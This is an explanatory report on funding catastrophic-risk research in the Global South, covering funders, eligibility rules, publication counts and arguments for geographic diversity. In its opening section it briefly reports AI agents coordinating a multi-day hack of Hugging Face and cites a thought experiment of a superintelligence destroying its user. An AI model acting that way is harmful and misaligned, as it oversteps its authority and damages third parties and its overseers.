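# Funding catastrophic-risk research in the Global South: fellowships, visits and university partnerships

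## What catastrophic-risk research is and who pays for it

Catastrophic-risk research is the study of events that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck living conditions across the world, and of ways to prevent or survive them. Its subjects include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Philosophers, risk analysts, climate modellers, biologists and computer scientists work on it, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some funders now pay for this research in poorer countries, or for researchers from those countries to take part in it elsewhere.

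### The two kinds of risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious loss of well-being on a global scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of comparable size. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples of such a loss. Researchers mostly treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks.

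Researchers have not agreed on how many deaths make a catastrophe global. Sundaram and Mani (2025) set out the competing thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose 2008 book brought the term "global catastrophic risk" into use, suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation preferred a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter of the population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food. Covid-19 meets the lowest threshold on the higher estimates of its deaths (up to 20 million) but falls far short of the others. Even the 1918 influenza killed at most an estimated 5.4% of the people then alive. A funder offering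 money for "global catastrophic risk" may or may not intend to cover another pandemic like Covid-19, so it helps to ask before writing a proposal.

The standard example from AI is a very capable system with a badly chosen goal. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2002 version, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. AI agents have already done harm on a far smaller scale. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days.

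In biology, the usual example is a pathogen that is engineered to be more dangerous than any in nature and spreads faster than governments can contain it.

Nuclear war could kill people far from the fighting, because soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named this "nuclear winter". Whether it would be a global catastrophe or an existential one is a separate question; the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1983 that extinction was a real possibility. Food supply is a research subject of its own because dust from an asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption would also dim the sun, and people would need food after any of these disasters.

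### A field that grew around a few institutes

Scientists have warned about the end of civilisation since at least 1945, when veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by Bostrom that treated all existential risks as one subject. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, in Oxford in 2005. Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened in Cambridge in 2011 according to Sundaram and Mani, who work there, or in 2012 according to Beard and Torres. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) has an address in Colorado. Jehn, who works at ALLFED, and colleagues find that a distinct body of papers on food security and global resilience begins in 2015.

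The field is still small. Jehn and colleagues searched an open catalogue of scholarly work for either term and counted about 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Some of these documents mention the risks only in passing.

Much of the growth came from donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or a career will do the most good. Beard and Torres think these resources were perhaps the movement's largest contribution to the field. The money helped to start CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Effective altruists chose subjects by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem was. This led many of them to AI and biological risks, since nuclear security and climate change already had other backers. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have withheld criticism of the movement for fear of losing funds. They offer no evidence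 that this happened, but the worry is reasonable, and it would apply with more force to a new group in a poorer country with a single foreign donor.

### Who pays, and how they decide

The largest private funder considered here is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

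Staff at Coefficient Giving decide which grants to make. One staff member investigates a proposal, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. In one recent case, it approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving also looks for people to start organisations, and says that many of the most likely founders now work at frontier AI companies. Few of these companies are in Africa or Latin America, so a search that starts with them will tend to miss people in both regions.

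Projects on nuclear war or food have a narrower route to funding. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The fund has made over 250 grants totalling more than $400 million. It pays for academic research, research fellowships and support for career changes, though AI and bioengineering remain its main concerns. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, advertises a rolling call covering fellowships, residencies and visitor programmes at any career stage.

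Coefficient Giving has also put money towards research on how AI affects poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10–30 million, open until 21 August 2026, on how AI could change health, work and policy, with attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. A grant under such a call could go to an economist in Nairobi or Boston, so someone reading a budget can easily mistake research about a country for research by people in it.

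Manifund, a regranting platform, works on a much smaller scale. It gives budgets to outside experts ("regrantors"), who find projects and recommend grants. Manifund reviews each recommendation and pays out the money. In 2025 each regrantor had a budget of at least $100,000 and could make quick grants to early projects, typically of $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million that year. For 2026 Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for AI safety, according to its *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

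Manifund defends this model by arguing that any one grantmaker is limited by "their networks, geographic locations, and areas of expertise", and that many part-time grantmakers will together notice more. That is fair, but the regrantors have the same limits. The first ten regrantors named for 2025 included staff of Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research. Someone in Lagos who knows nobody in those circles may find it harder to reach a regrantor than to answer a published call with a deadline.

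Public development funders publish calls for research proposals. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) is a Crown corporation that the Canadian parliament created in 1970 to support research in developing countries. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) is the ministry for diplomacy and aid. The two jointly run AI for Development (AI4D), which invited applications through IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025). The call was open from 7 August to 17 September 2025 and offered up to four grants of up to CAD 1 million each, for no more than 36 months. Individuals could not apply. A lead organisation needed legal status, the capacity to manage a grant and a team with relevant expertise. Reviewers scored proposals against criteria that included scientific rigour.

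These funders have different interests from Coefficient Giving's. The four themes of that call were labour, productivity, poverty and inequality, and "AI colonialism", and a study of engineered pandemics or runaway AI would have fitted none of them. The closest public equivalent to catastrophic-risk funding is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, which IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025) announced. The hub aims to give Africa a voice in debates on AI safety, but also to support democratic resilience and inclusive development. Faruqui's *Three ways Canada can contribute to the global development of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI4D has grown to more than CAD 100 million and 13 African laboratories and is expanding into Asia. An applicant with a catastrophic-risk project would have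 to show these funders how it helps development, and the work would probably shift somewhat as a result.

### Where the Global South begins

"Global South" is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Funders do not have to follow any single list, so each programme decides which countries to include.

ILINA, a research programme in Nairobi, defined the Global South in the research agenda for its 2025 junior fellowship. It included the countries usually described that way, except China and the "Asian Tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), because it wanted research on places with similar social and economic conditions. The definition covers what fellows should study, not who may apply. In its African call, IDRC instead based eligibility on a list of countries and on where the lead organisation is registered.

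Whether a researcher at a Singapore university could hold a fellowship depends on how the funder defines the Global South. A funder that used ILINA's definition would exclude the researcher. But a session at the India AI Impact Summit, listed in the programme that IDRC (2026) published, presented language projects in Africa, India and Singapore as examples of South-South cooperation, and a funder that followed that usage would include the researcher. Under the African call, the university could not lead a project, but it could join a consortium and receive part of the grant.

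If the Singaporean researcher takes a job at an institute in Nairobi, the institute can lead regardless of the researcher's nationality, while Cambridge cannot lead even if its researcher is Kenyan. A rule based on employers puts money into institutions in the region but excludes people who have left, whereas a rule based on nationality could fund a Kenyan professor who has been in Cambridge for twenty years and has no plan to return. Either rule may suit a given purpose, but a funder should name the eligible countries in the call and state whether eligibility depends on birth, citizenship, residence or employment.

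### From a donor to a researcher

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs; the rest goes to regrantors' budgets. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public index of the grants, lists an April 2026 grant of $502 from the regrantor Ryan Kidd for one person's travel from China to ControlConf, an AI safety conference. Under Manifund's procedure, which involves no university, Kidd recommends the grant, and Manifund checks it and sends the money.

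Public money goes through more organisations before it reaches researchers. The Canadian parliament and the FCDO fund IDRC, which signs a contract with one lead organisation, which passes money on to up to four partners, who pay the researchers. If the lead organisation and four partners split CAD 1 million evenly over three years, each would have about CAD 67,000 a year. A researcher without an institution cannot get this money, except perhaps through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds grants for projects with no legal entity of their own.

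Whoever pays, the money for researchers in the Global South mostly takes one of three forms. A targeted position is a paid research post or fellowship that a funder reserves for, or designs around, people from or based in the region. It buys somebody's time, often for a year or more. A visitor subsidy covers travel, visa, housing and living costs so that a researcher can spend weeks or months at another institution, usually an established centre such as CSER. (The $502 trip is a very small relative of this, since a conference lasts only days.)

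In a partnership, two or more institutions share projects, staff or students and have some agreement about who controls the budget. The Cape Town hub is one example. According to the University of Cape Town's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*, the hub is based at the university, co-led by the Global Center on AI Governance, and funded by the FCDO and IDRC.

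## How concentrated the research is, and why

Jehn and colleagues, who made the first systematic count of the field's literature, found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom write about 60% of the publications on global catastrophic and existential risk. Researchers disagree about whether this concentration does harm, but the figure needs a closer look first because a funder may quote it in a strategy or measure a programme against it in five years.

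### How Jehn and colleagues counted

A search of the open catalogue OpenAlex on 3 July 2024 for the English phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" returned 3,437 documents. The search covered titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had it, the full text.

Many of the documents were irrelevant, because people also use "existential risk" for anything that might destroy a company or an industry, or kill a single patient. To separate these uses from research on threats to humanity, the team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A reference that everybody cites is weak evidence of a connection, so the team divided the link from each shared reference by the number of times the whole dataset cites it. For example, if 100 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, any two of them gain a link of 0.01 from it. If only four documents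 cite a study of grain storage, any two of them gain 0.25.

A program called VOSviewer then sorted the linked documents into clusters. The team removed clusters of five documents or fewer, along with documents that had little or no overlap with the rest. All nine authors read the remaining titles and abstracts and dropped eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant. After a closer reading, they dropped three more small clusters because so few of the documents in them dealt with the subject. This left ten main clusters, on subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics and food security, and the team kept 1,105 documents for the review.

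Sorting documents by their reference lists may have affected the geographic results. Roughly half of the documents had no connection to the main group, and the team left them out of its charts. When the team scanned them by hand, it found relevant work, including several books. Some had dropped out only because OpenAlex held a faulty reference list or none. A Kenyan paper on famine after a volcanic eruption could also drop out if it cited East African agronomists and nobody from Oxford or Cambridge. How often such papers were left out is unknown.

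### Where the authors work

After the United States and the United Kingdom, the substantial contributors are Germany, Australia and Canada. The vast majority of authors work in countries that belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. OECD membership is a rough stand-in for the Global North. China and India are not members, but Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica are, so that majority may include some Latin American authors.

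These figures go by the employer's country, so a Kenyan at Cambridge adds to the British total and a British academic employed in Nairobi adds to Kenya's. A paper from ALLFED, which has a Colorado address, would normally count as American wherever the writer lives. This is the right measure for a funder that decides eligibility by employer, but it is of little use to one that decides by nationality, because it doesn't identify the Kenyans already working in Cambridge.

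Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have written the most documents. Many of the other prolific authors work or have worked at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAlex mainly records universities, not the institutes within them, so the team presumably relied on its own knowledge of who works where. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in two of the clusters, on the field's foundations and on food security.

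Sundaram, who also worked on the first count, made a second with Mani, which they call crude. They searched Scopus, a commercial catalogue, for English-language work up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". American and British authors accounted for 64.8% of the literature, and authors elsewhere in Europe for 38.8%. These shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each. The 64.8% is therefore only roughly comparable with Jehn and colleagues' 60%.

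Sundaram and Mani also give figures for three poorer regions, which the table shows beside each region's approximate share of the world's population. The document numbers are rough upper limits because any document that turned up in both searches would be counted twice.

| Region | Share of documents | Approximate number | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 64.8% | 380 | 5% |
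| South America | 3.4% | 20 | 5% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 3.6% | 21 | about a third |
| Africa | 1.1% | 6 | nearly a fifth |

South America does much better than the other two regions, with about two-thirds of the share its population would suggest. Africa's share is about six papers. One productive doctoral student could double that, so a funder should not give much weight to a change of one or two percentage points.

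Institutes are about as concentrated as papers. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their own appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University among the four university institutes mainly dedicated to the subject. The other two are CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. The appendix also names 14 university centres that study existential risk among other things; 11 are American, and the others are in Stockholm, Copenhagen and Hamburg. It has one entry from Latin America, the think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, and omits ILINA, the Nairobi programme. The list is a poor starting point for a funder looking for partners in Africa or Asia.

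### What the counts miss

The OpenAlex search finds a paper in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese only if it contains one of the two English phrases, most likely in a translated abstract. Sundaram and Mani looked only at English-language work. Neither count measures how much catastrophic-risk research exists in other languages, and the countries they undercount most are those where academics publish at home in a national language.

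Vocabulary may matter even more. Jehn and colleagues point out that their search finds work that uses the two terms, while the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. It includes decades of research on nuclear war and studies of simultaneous harvest failures and extreme climate change. The search missed a study that Jehn himself led, on seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because it contains neither term. A hydrologist in Dhaka who models a failed monsoon, or a virologist in Kinshasa, has even less reason to use terms that an Oxford philosopher made popular.

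Some of the missing work, though, comes from richer countries. One group that Jehn and colleagues name, at the University of Helsinki, studies global food shocks without calling them catastrophic risks. A lot of technical work on AI appears only on the AI Alignment Forum, and other work in the field appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scholarly catalogues cover neither forum. Since so many people in the field work at British and American institutes, adding those posts could well raise the two countries' share.

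As a hypothetical example, if 663 of the 1,105 documents were American or British, their share would be exactly 60%, but adding papers that the search missed could change it.

| Papers missed (illustration) | US and UK papers | All papers | US and UK share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 663 | 1,105 | 60% |
| 200, all from other countries | 663 | 1,305 | 51% |
| 200, half from the US and UK | 763 | 1,305 | 58% |
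| 1,547, all from other countries | 663 | 2,652 | 25% |

Adding 200 missing papers from other countries would lower the American and British share to about 51%. If half of the 200 were American or British, the share would hardly change. Lowering it to 25% would take 1,547 missing papers from other countries, more than the team kept. There may be that many, given how much people write about climate and disease, but including them would mean measuring disaster research in general. A cautious estimate is that American and British authors write around half or more of the work that goes by these two names.

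### How other fields compare

Some of this concentration exists because research in all fields is unevenly distributed across countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly a hundred researchers per million people, compared with several thousand in the United Kingdom or the United States. Africa also produces few papers on materials science or linguistics.

The United States and the United Kingdom publish well under half of the world's science, and China now publishes more papers than the United States. Yet in Jehn and colleagues' count, China is among the countries that contribute few authors. The English search terms may explain part of this, but are unlikely to explain all of it, because Chinese scientists publish a great deal in English.

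AI safety research is a closer comparison. The online table *ai safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists for each country the number of articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an organisation there.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
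| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 |

If 11,829 articles are 21% of the Observatory's total, that total is about 56,000, some sixteen times what Jehn and colleagues' search returned. The Observatory must therefore be counting many articles that have little to do with catastrophe. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work, which makes every country's share look smaller than it is. For both reasons, the 25% for the United States and the United Kingdom in the Observatory's data can't be compared directly with the 60% in catastrophic-risk research.

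The order of the countries is more informative, because missing data should affect it less. China comes second and India is almost level with the United Kingdom, whereas in catastrophic-risk research Germany, Australia and Canada follow the leading two. Evidently many people in China and India work on making AI systems safe in some sense but do not describe this as research on existential risk. A funder that wants more catastrophic-risk researchers in India could start with those already there, and would not need to train anyone from scratch.

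Influence is more concentrated than output. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, 44% of the most-cited AI safety articles had American-affiliated authors, 18% had Chinese-affiliated authors and 17% had European-affiliated authors. "Most-cited" means the top tenth of articles within each publication year, so countries whose articles are mostly recent are not at a disadvantage. They are at a disadvantage in the table's averages, which probably partly explains India's 13 citations per article. The analysis covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and the Observatory describes its numbers as fuzzy estimates. Still, the gap between 44% and 21% is wide. It may reflect better papers, or authors whose colleagues read and cite one another, and citation counts cannot show which.

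Counts of AI safety researchers or grants by country would help a funder more than counts of papers, but published headcounts tend to give only a world total.

### Founders, donors and the first institutes

Jehn and colleagues attribute the field's geographic concentration to the location of its main institutes, and this explanation has the best support. The field's most prolific authors do cluster at a few organisations, all in the United States or the United Kingdom.

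The explanation is also partly circular, because Bostrom, and later Ćirković with him, popularised the terms that the team searched for. People who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, or at the institutes that followed, learned to use those terms for their research. A search for the terms is therefore more likely to find their work than research on the same dangers done in Jakarta.

Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade. Jehn and colleagues rank him among the three most influential researchers in the field, based on citations and how prominently OpenAlex ranks their work. Serbia is not a rich country and does not belong to the OECD, so important work was possible outside the main centres, though one case doesn't show that it was easy. Philosophers and astronomers also need less equipment than virologists.

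It is harder to say whether it mattered where the donors lived. The effective altruist donors who helped to start CSER and the Future of Life Institute may have favoured people they could meet in person. Or they may have backed the few academics already working on the subject, who happened to be in Oxford and Cambridge. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which early proposals from other countries the donors turned down, if they received any, and no one has published that information.

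Government demand is another possible explanation. In 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which led the research organisation RAND to write a national assessment of these risks. Jehn and colleagues note that many other countries do not consider such research in their risk assessments. Researchers there have no obvious client at home. The Act came too late to explain how the concentration began, but it may help to maintain it.

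### Personal networks and unpaid work

People tend to hire people they know, or people a trusted colleague knows. In a field with a handful of institutes, this could keep jobs in the same few cities for decades without anyone intending it.

The evidence is thin. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) discusses how diverse the field is, but it draws partly on the experience of the researchers in the field who wrote it and does not claim to give a definitive answer. Jehn and colleagues mention biased professional networks, but only as a cause of the field's gender imbalance. About 75% of authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. Their point about networks comes from studies of science in general. It is reasonable to think that such networks also exclude most people in the Global South, but nobody has shown this for existential risk research.

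Sundaram and Mani write that much of the field's output appears on forums or circulates informally as Google Documents, though they say this is anecdotal. Outsiders can read the forums, but to see a draft they have to know someone it has been shared with. By the time a journal publishes the final version, the discussion may have moved on.

Grant decisions are better documented than hiring decisions. Manifund openly relies on its regrantors' networks, and networks very likely have some effect on hiring too. Institutes could show whether they do by publishing how many people from each country applied for a post, how many were interviewed, and how the person hired had heard of it. They would also need to record visa problems, or they might mistake the effect of immigration rules for a hiring preference.

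Unpaid entry work may help explain the concentration, but this is pure conjecture at present. The reasoning is that newcomers have to show some promise before anyone will pay them for research, so they spend months writing forum posts or helping with someone else's project for nothing. Six months of this is easier for a graduate in London with savings, or with parents nearby, than for one in Lagos who supports a family. Neither Jehn and colleagues nor Sundaram and Mani measured this effect. Unpaid online work might also help people in poorer countries, since anyone with an internet connection can post on a forum and the alternative might be an internship in California. A fellowship programme could gather evidence by asking applicants how many unpaid hours they had worked before applying and how they had supported themselves during that time.

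### Journals and conferences

No journal covers the whole field. Jehn and colleagues found two apparent candidates, *Futures* and *AI & Society*, but when they split the results by cluster, *Futures* mattered only for the foundational papers, and *AI & Society* only for AI and for a cluster on reasoning about risk. *Futures* is also a subscription journal, so a researcher whose university cannot afford it has to write to the author or find a free copy.

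The lack of a dedicated journal may not have much to do with geography, since it is a nuisance for researchers in Cambridge too. It probably hurts outsiders more, because researchers at an established centre can ask colleagues where to send a paper, but that is an inference. Jehn and colleagues suggest a journal that is free for readers and authors, or a curated collection of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They admit that the field may be too small for its own journal.

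The case is stronger for conferences. Jehn and colleagues say that almost all of the field's conferences are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the two they name take place at Stanford and Cambridge. A trip to California costs more from Nairobi than from San Francisco, even without counting the visa. Nobody has measured how many people would have entered the field if a conference had been nearer. Jehn and colleagues think researchers outside the two countries find it difficult to get started, and they recommend more conferences, but they offer no data on who attended the existing ones or who wanted to and couldn't.

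A funder could test this by paying for one meeting, in Cape Town for example, and checking two years later whether people who met there had written anything together. The test would be weak without a comparison group, but better than what exists now.

### National research budgets

Most countries in the Global South spend well under 1% of national income on research, while the United States spends more than 3%. As a result, poorer countries have fewer paid research posts in every subject. Academics there are often busy with teaching, and the limited public funding tends to go to health, farming and other problems that voters recognise. Researchers studying human extinction would struggle to get that funding, as they do in rich countries, which is why private donors matter so much.

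Research budgets don't explain the whole pattern. China spends more on research than any country except perhaps the United States, but Jehn and colleagues counted few authors there. The United Kingdom's spending is middling for a rich country, yet it is one of the field's two leading countries. A general lack of science funding seems to explain why Africa has so few researchers in any subject, but the early institutes in Oxford and Cambridge better explain the United Kingdom's prominence.

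No private funder will make up for the shortfall in Nigeria's or Pakistan's research budget. But a small grant could noticeably raise a country's share of catastrophic-risk research, because the whole field produces only around 150 documents a year. If four researchers at a new group in Lagos each wrote two papers a year and used the field's own terms, they would account for 5% of the total, several times the share that Sundaram and Mani found for all of Africa.

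## Deciding what the funding is meant to achieve

Funders may want to find talented people whom the field has overlooked, use knowledge that only people in a region have, make the field's judgements more representative of humanity, or reach governments that outsiders cannot. Each purpose calls for a different kind of grantee. Few funders will want to raise a country's share of the field's papers for its own sake.

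Suppose a funder can pay for one two-year post in the Global South. The applicants are a mathematics graduate in Lagos with excellent marks but no publications, an agronomist in Malawi who has studied failed maize harvests for twenty years, an Indonesian ethicist who rejects most of what the field assumes about the future, and a former Kenyan trade negotiator who knows many of the region's science officials. All four might do well, but a funder whose stated aim is "more researchers from the Global South" has no basis for choosing between them.

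### Four applicants for one post

The graduate is the best choice for a funder looking for overlooked talent. In *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) argue that the more people work on a problem, the more likely somebody is to solve it, so a field that shuts people out harms itself. They write mainly about disabled people but extend the point to other groups, including people from the Global South. One of their examples is the physicist Stephen Hawking, an early adviser to CSER, who kept working as his impairment grew because he had the support he needed. For the graduate in Lagos, that support might be a salary and a supervisor.

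A funder with this purpose doesn't need to care where the graduate ends up. If she moves to California and does excellent work on AI there, the grant has succeeded. A funder trying to build up research in Nigeria would see the same move as brain drain.

The agronomist suits a funder that wants local knowledge. Wells-Jensen and Beard suggest, without giving evidence, that the experts on adapting to climate change may be found in the Arctic, in the tropics and on small islands rather than at elite universities. The case is easier to make for food. A global model can estimate how far maize yields would fall after a nuclear war, but somebody in Malawi is more likely to know whether farmers there could get cassava cuttings in time. The Spanish-language study of Argentina's food supply in such a disaster needed similar knowledge. Other questions need much less of it. A test of whether an AI system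 deceives its users works much the same in Lilongwe as in London. So a funder with this purpose should choose the research question first and then look for the person.

The ethicist would appeal to a funder that worries about whose values guide the field. In a CSER (2024) statement, 27 researchers and supporters, including the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Toby Ord, recall academics who wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve. The campaigns that followed did great harm to people judged unfit to make their own reproductive choices. The signatories name no country, but India's mass sterilisation drive of the 1970s is probably the best-known case. But Indian officials ran that drive, so an Indian demographer on an expert panel might well have approved of it, while the poor villagers who faced sterilisation were most likely to object.

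A funder that wants to reach governments would hire a trade negotiator. Two of the research questions for ILINA's 2025 junior fellowship concern this goal. One asks how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI that can match or exceed people at almost every cognitive task. The other asks what levers these governments and their citizens have to steer AI development towards safety. ILINA offers the questions as starting points for projects and doesn't answer them. Possible levers include access to a large market such as India's, minerals that chip and battery makers need, and votes at the United Nations. Someone who has sat through trade talks is better placed than a new graduate to judge which of these a government would use.

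These governments are more open than they may seem. The FCDO already works with many of them, and a Cambridge academic can write to a ministry in Nairobi and may get a reply. But officials usually have no reason to keep calling the academic after the visit. Before paying for this kind of work, a funder should ask applicants to name the office that would use it and someone there who has agreed to talk to them.

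### The argument for representation

Of the four purposes, representation has the longest written defence, which Cremer and Kemp set out in *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology would be valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, including that of people who don't yet exist. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

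Their argument for widening the field has four main premises:

1. Judgements about existential risk depend partly on values.
2. The people who make these judgements hold unusual values and come from a narrow section of humanity.
3. Governments and international bodies listen to them.
4. Diverse groups reason better than uniform ones, and the wider public restrains dangerous plans.

Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field should recruit people with different beliefs and put its policy proposals before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

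They support the first premise with Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that absurd, and whether someone accepts the definition will affect their advice about slowing down AI.

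The evidence for the second premise is patchier. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Neither survey covered existential risk researchers or the general public, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. Their claim about location is better supported, because the field is so geographically concentrated.

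They mention that a report by the UN Secretary-General used the idea of existential risk and that Boris Johnson, while prime minister, referred to Ord's work. This influence makes it harder to say that these scholars are only exploring ideas.

Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023) later made overlapping arguments in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, written on behalf of 18 people who had attended a workshop that May. They argue that the evidence on these risks is too thin to justify relying on a single approach, and that disagreement can lead to ideas nobody would have had alone. They add that a broad community can build political coalitions, and that it makes sense to hear several ethical views when nobody knows which is right. All this, they write, "entails" greater diversity of several kinds, including geographic. They ask for opportunities for people outside the United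 States and Northern Europe, on terms not dictated by those already in the field. Only one signatory, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, lists an affiliation with an organisation from the Global South.

In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard are more cautious. They ask how greater diversity could help the field, and say that people might reasonably give different answers. They also list pluralism, diversity and representation as separate matters for debate, which is useful because a field can have more of one without more of the others.

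### Whether the diversity has to be geographic

The claim that diverse groups reason better comes from a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their computer simulation of it, agents search a large circle of numbers for the highest one. Each agent has its own short list of step sizes and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher number. Members of a team take turns, each starting from the best position found so far. Teams picked at random did better on average than teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

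Diversity in this model means using different search methods. A Kenyan and an Englishman who both learned analytic philosophy in Oxford may use nearly the same methods, while an English anthropologist may use quite different ones. The agents also agree about which number is highest. People who study existential risk often disagree about which future is best, so the model doesn't show that bringing together people with different values helps.

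Cremer and Kemp list nine gaps in the field, and nationality is only one of them. They stress professional background most, because moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. When readers asked Futerman for specifics, he mostly described research that would use new methods, such as mapping how one disaster sets off another or borrowing ideas from disaster planning about why some people are more vulnerable than others. A funder could support nearly all of this research in London rather than in the Global South.

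Researchers in the same country and at the same institute can also hold very different ethical views. GCRI, Baum's institute, lists geographic location among the kinds of pluralism that can be valuable, but the example it gives is of ethical pluralism. Andrea Owe, one of its research associates, thinks the ultimate goal should be flourishing ecosystems, on Earth and eventually across the cosmos, while her colleagues often work from utilitarian ethics. They have written papers with her by setting that disagreement aside and focusing on how to prevent a catastrophe, which both views support.

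Improving reasoning is a good reason to hire people with unfamiliar methods. It is a reason for geographic diversity only where people in different countries have learned to think differently or know different things. That will often be true of agronomists. For ethicists, it depends more on what they have read and whom they argue with than on their nationality.

Consent is a better argument for geographic diversity. Policies on engineered pathogens or AI would affect people everywhere, but authors in two countries wrote most of the papers that Jehn and colleagues counted. The argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and most of them live outside those two countries. But a research post is a strange way to give them that say. Nobody elected the Indonesian ethicist, and she may have more in common with a professor in Oxford than with a rice farmer in Java. The signatories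 of the CSER statement want scientific methods and peer review to identify a threat, and everybody to have a say in how society responds. Surveys and citizens' assemblies, both of which Cremer and Kemp recommend, suit the second task.

The two strongest arguments for geographic diversity concern coalitions and overlooked talent. Coalitions need people in more countries, because a campaign for a treaty can't get far in Brazil without Brazilians. And if talented people in poor countries have fewer chances to enter the field, a search for overlooked talent should include those countries. Neither argument assumes that people from the Global South share a distinctive way of thinking.

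### Objections to funding by region

Readers of the pluralism statement on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it was vague. One called it "applause-lighting", meaning that it used words everyone approves of without committing to anything, and asked for a list of what the field should include and exclude. Another pointed out that nationalists and homophobes are also rare in the field, and that the signatories presumably didn't want more of them. Futerman agreed that they didn't. He called the vagueness a weakness, but said that such a varied group could not have signed anything more precise and that the aim was to start a debate. That is a fair defence of a public statement, but a call for applications has to be more precise because somebody must score the proposals.

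Commenters also disagreed about merit. One wanted a world where nationality didn't predict who could take part in research, but doubted that funders should prefer weaker applicants from under-represented backgrounds, and noted that this would often be illegal in hiring. The same commenter thought that if two people do equally well in an interview or trial task, the one who faced more obstacles is probably more able. A funder looking for overlooked talent could favour that person without lowering its standards, but it would need tests that don't simply reward a polished English essay.

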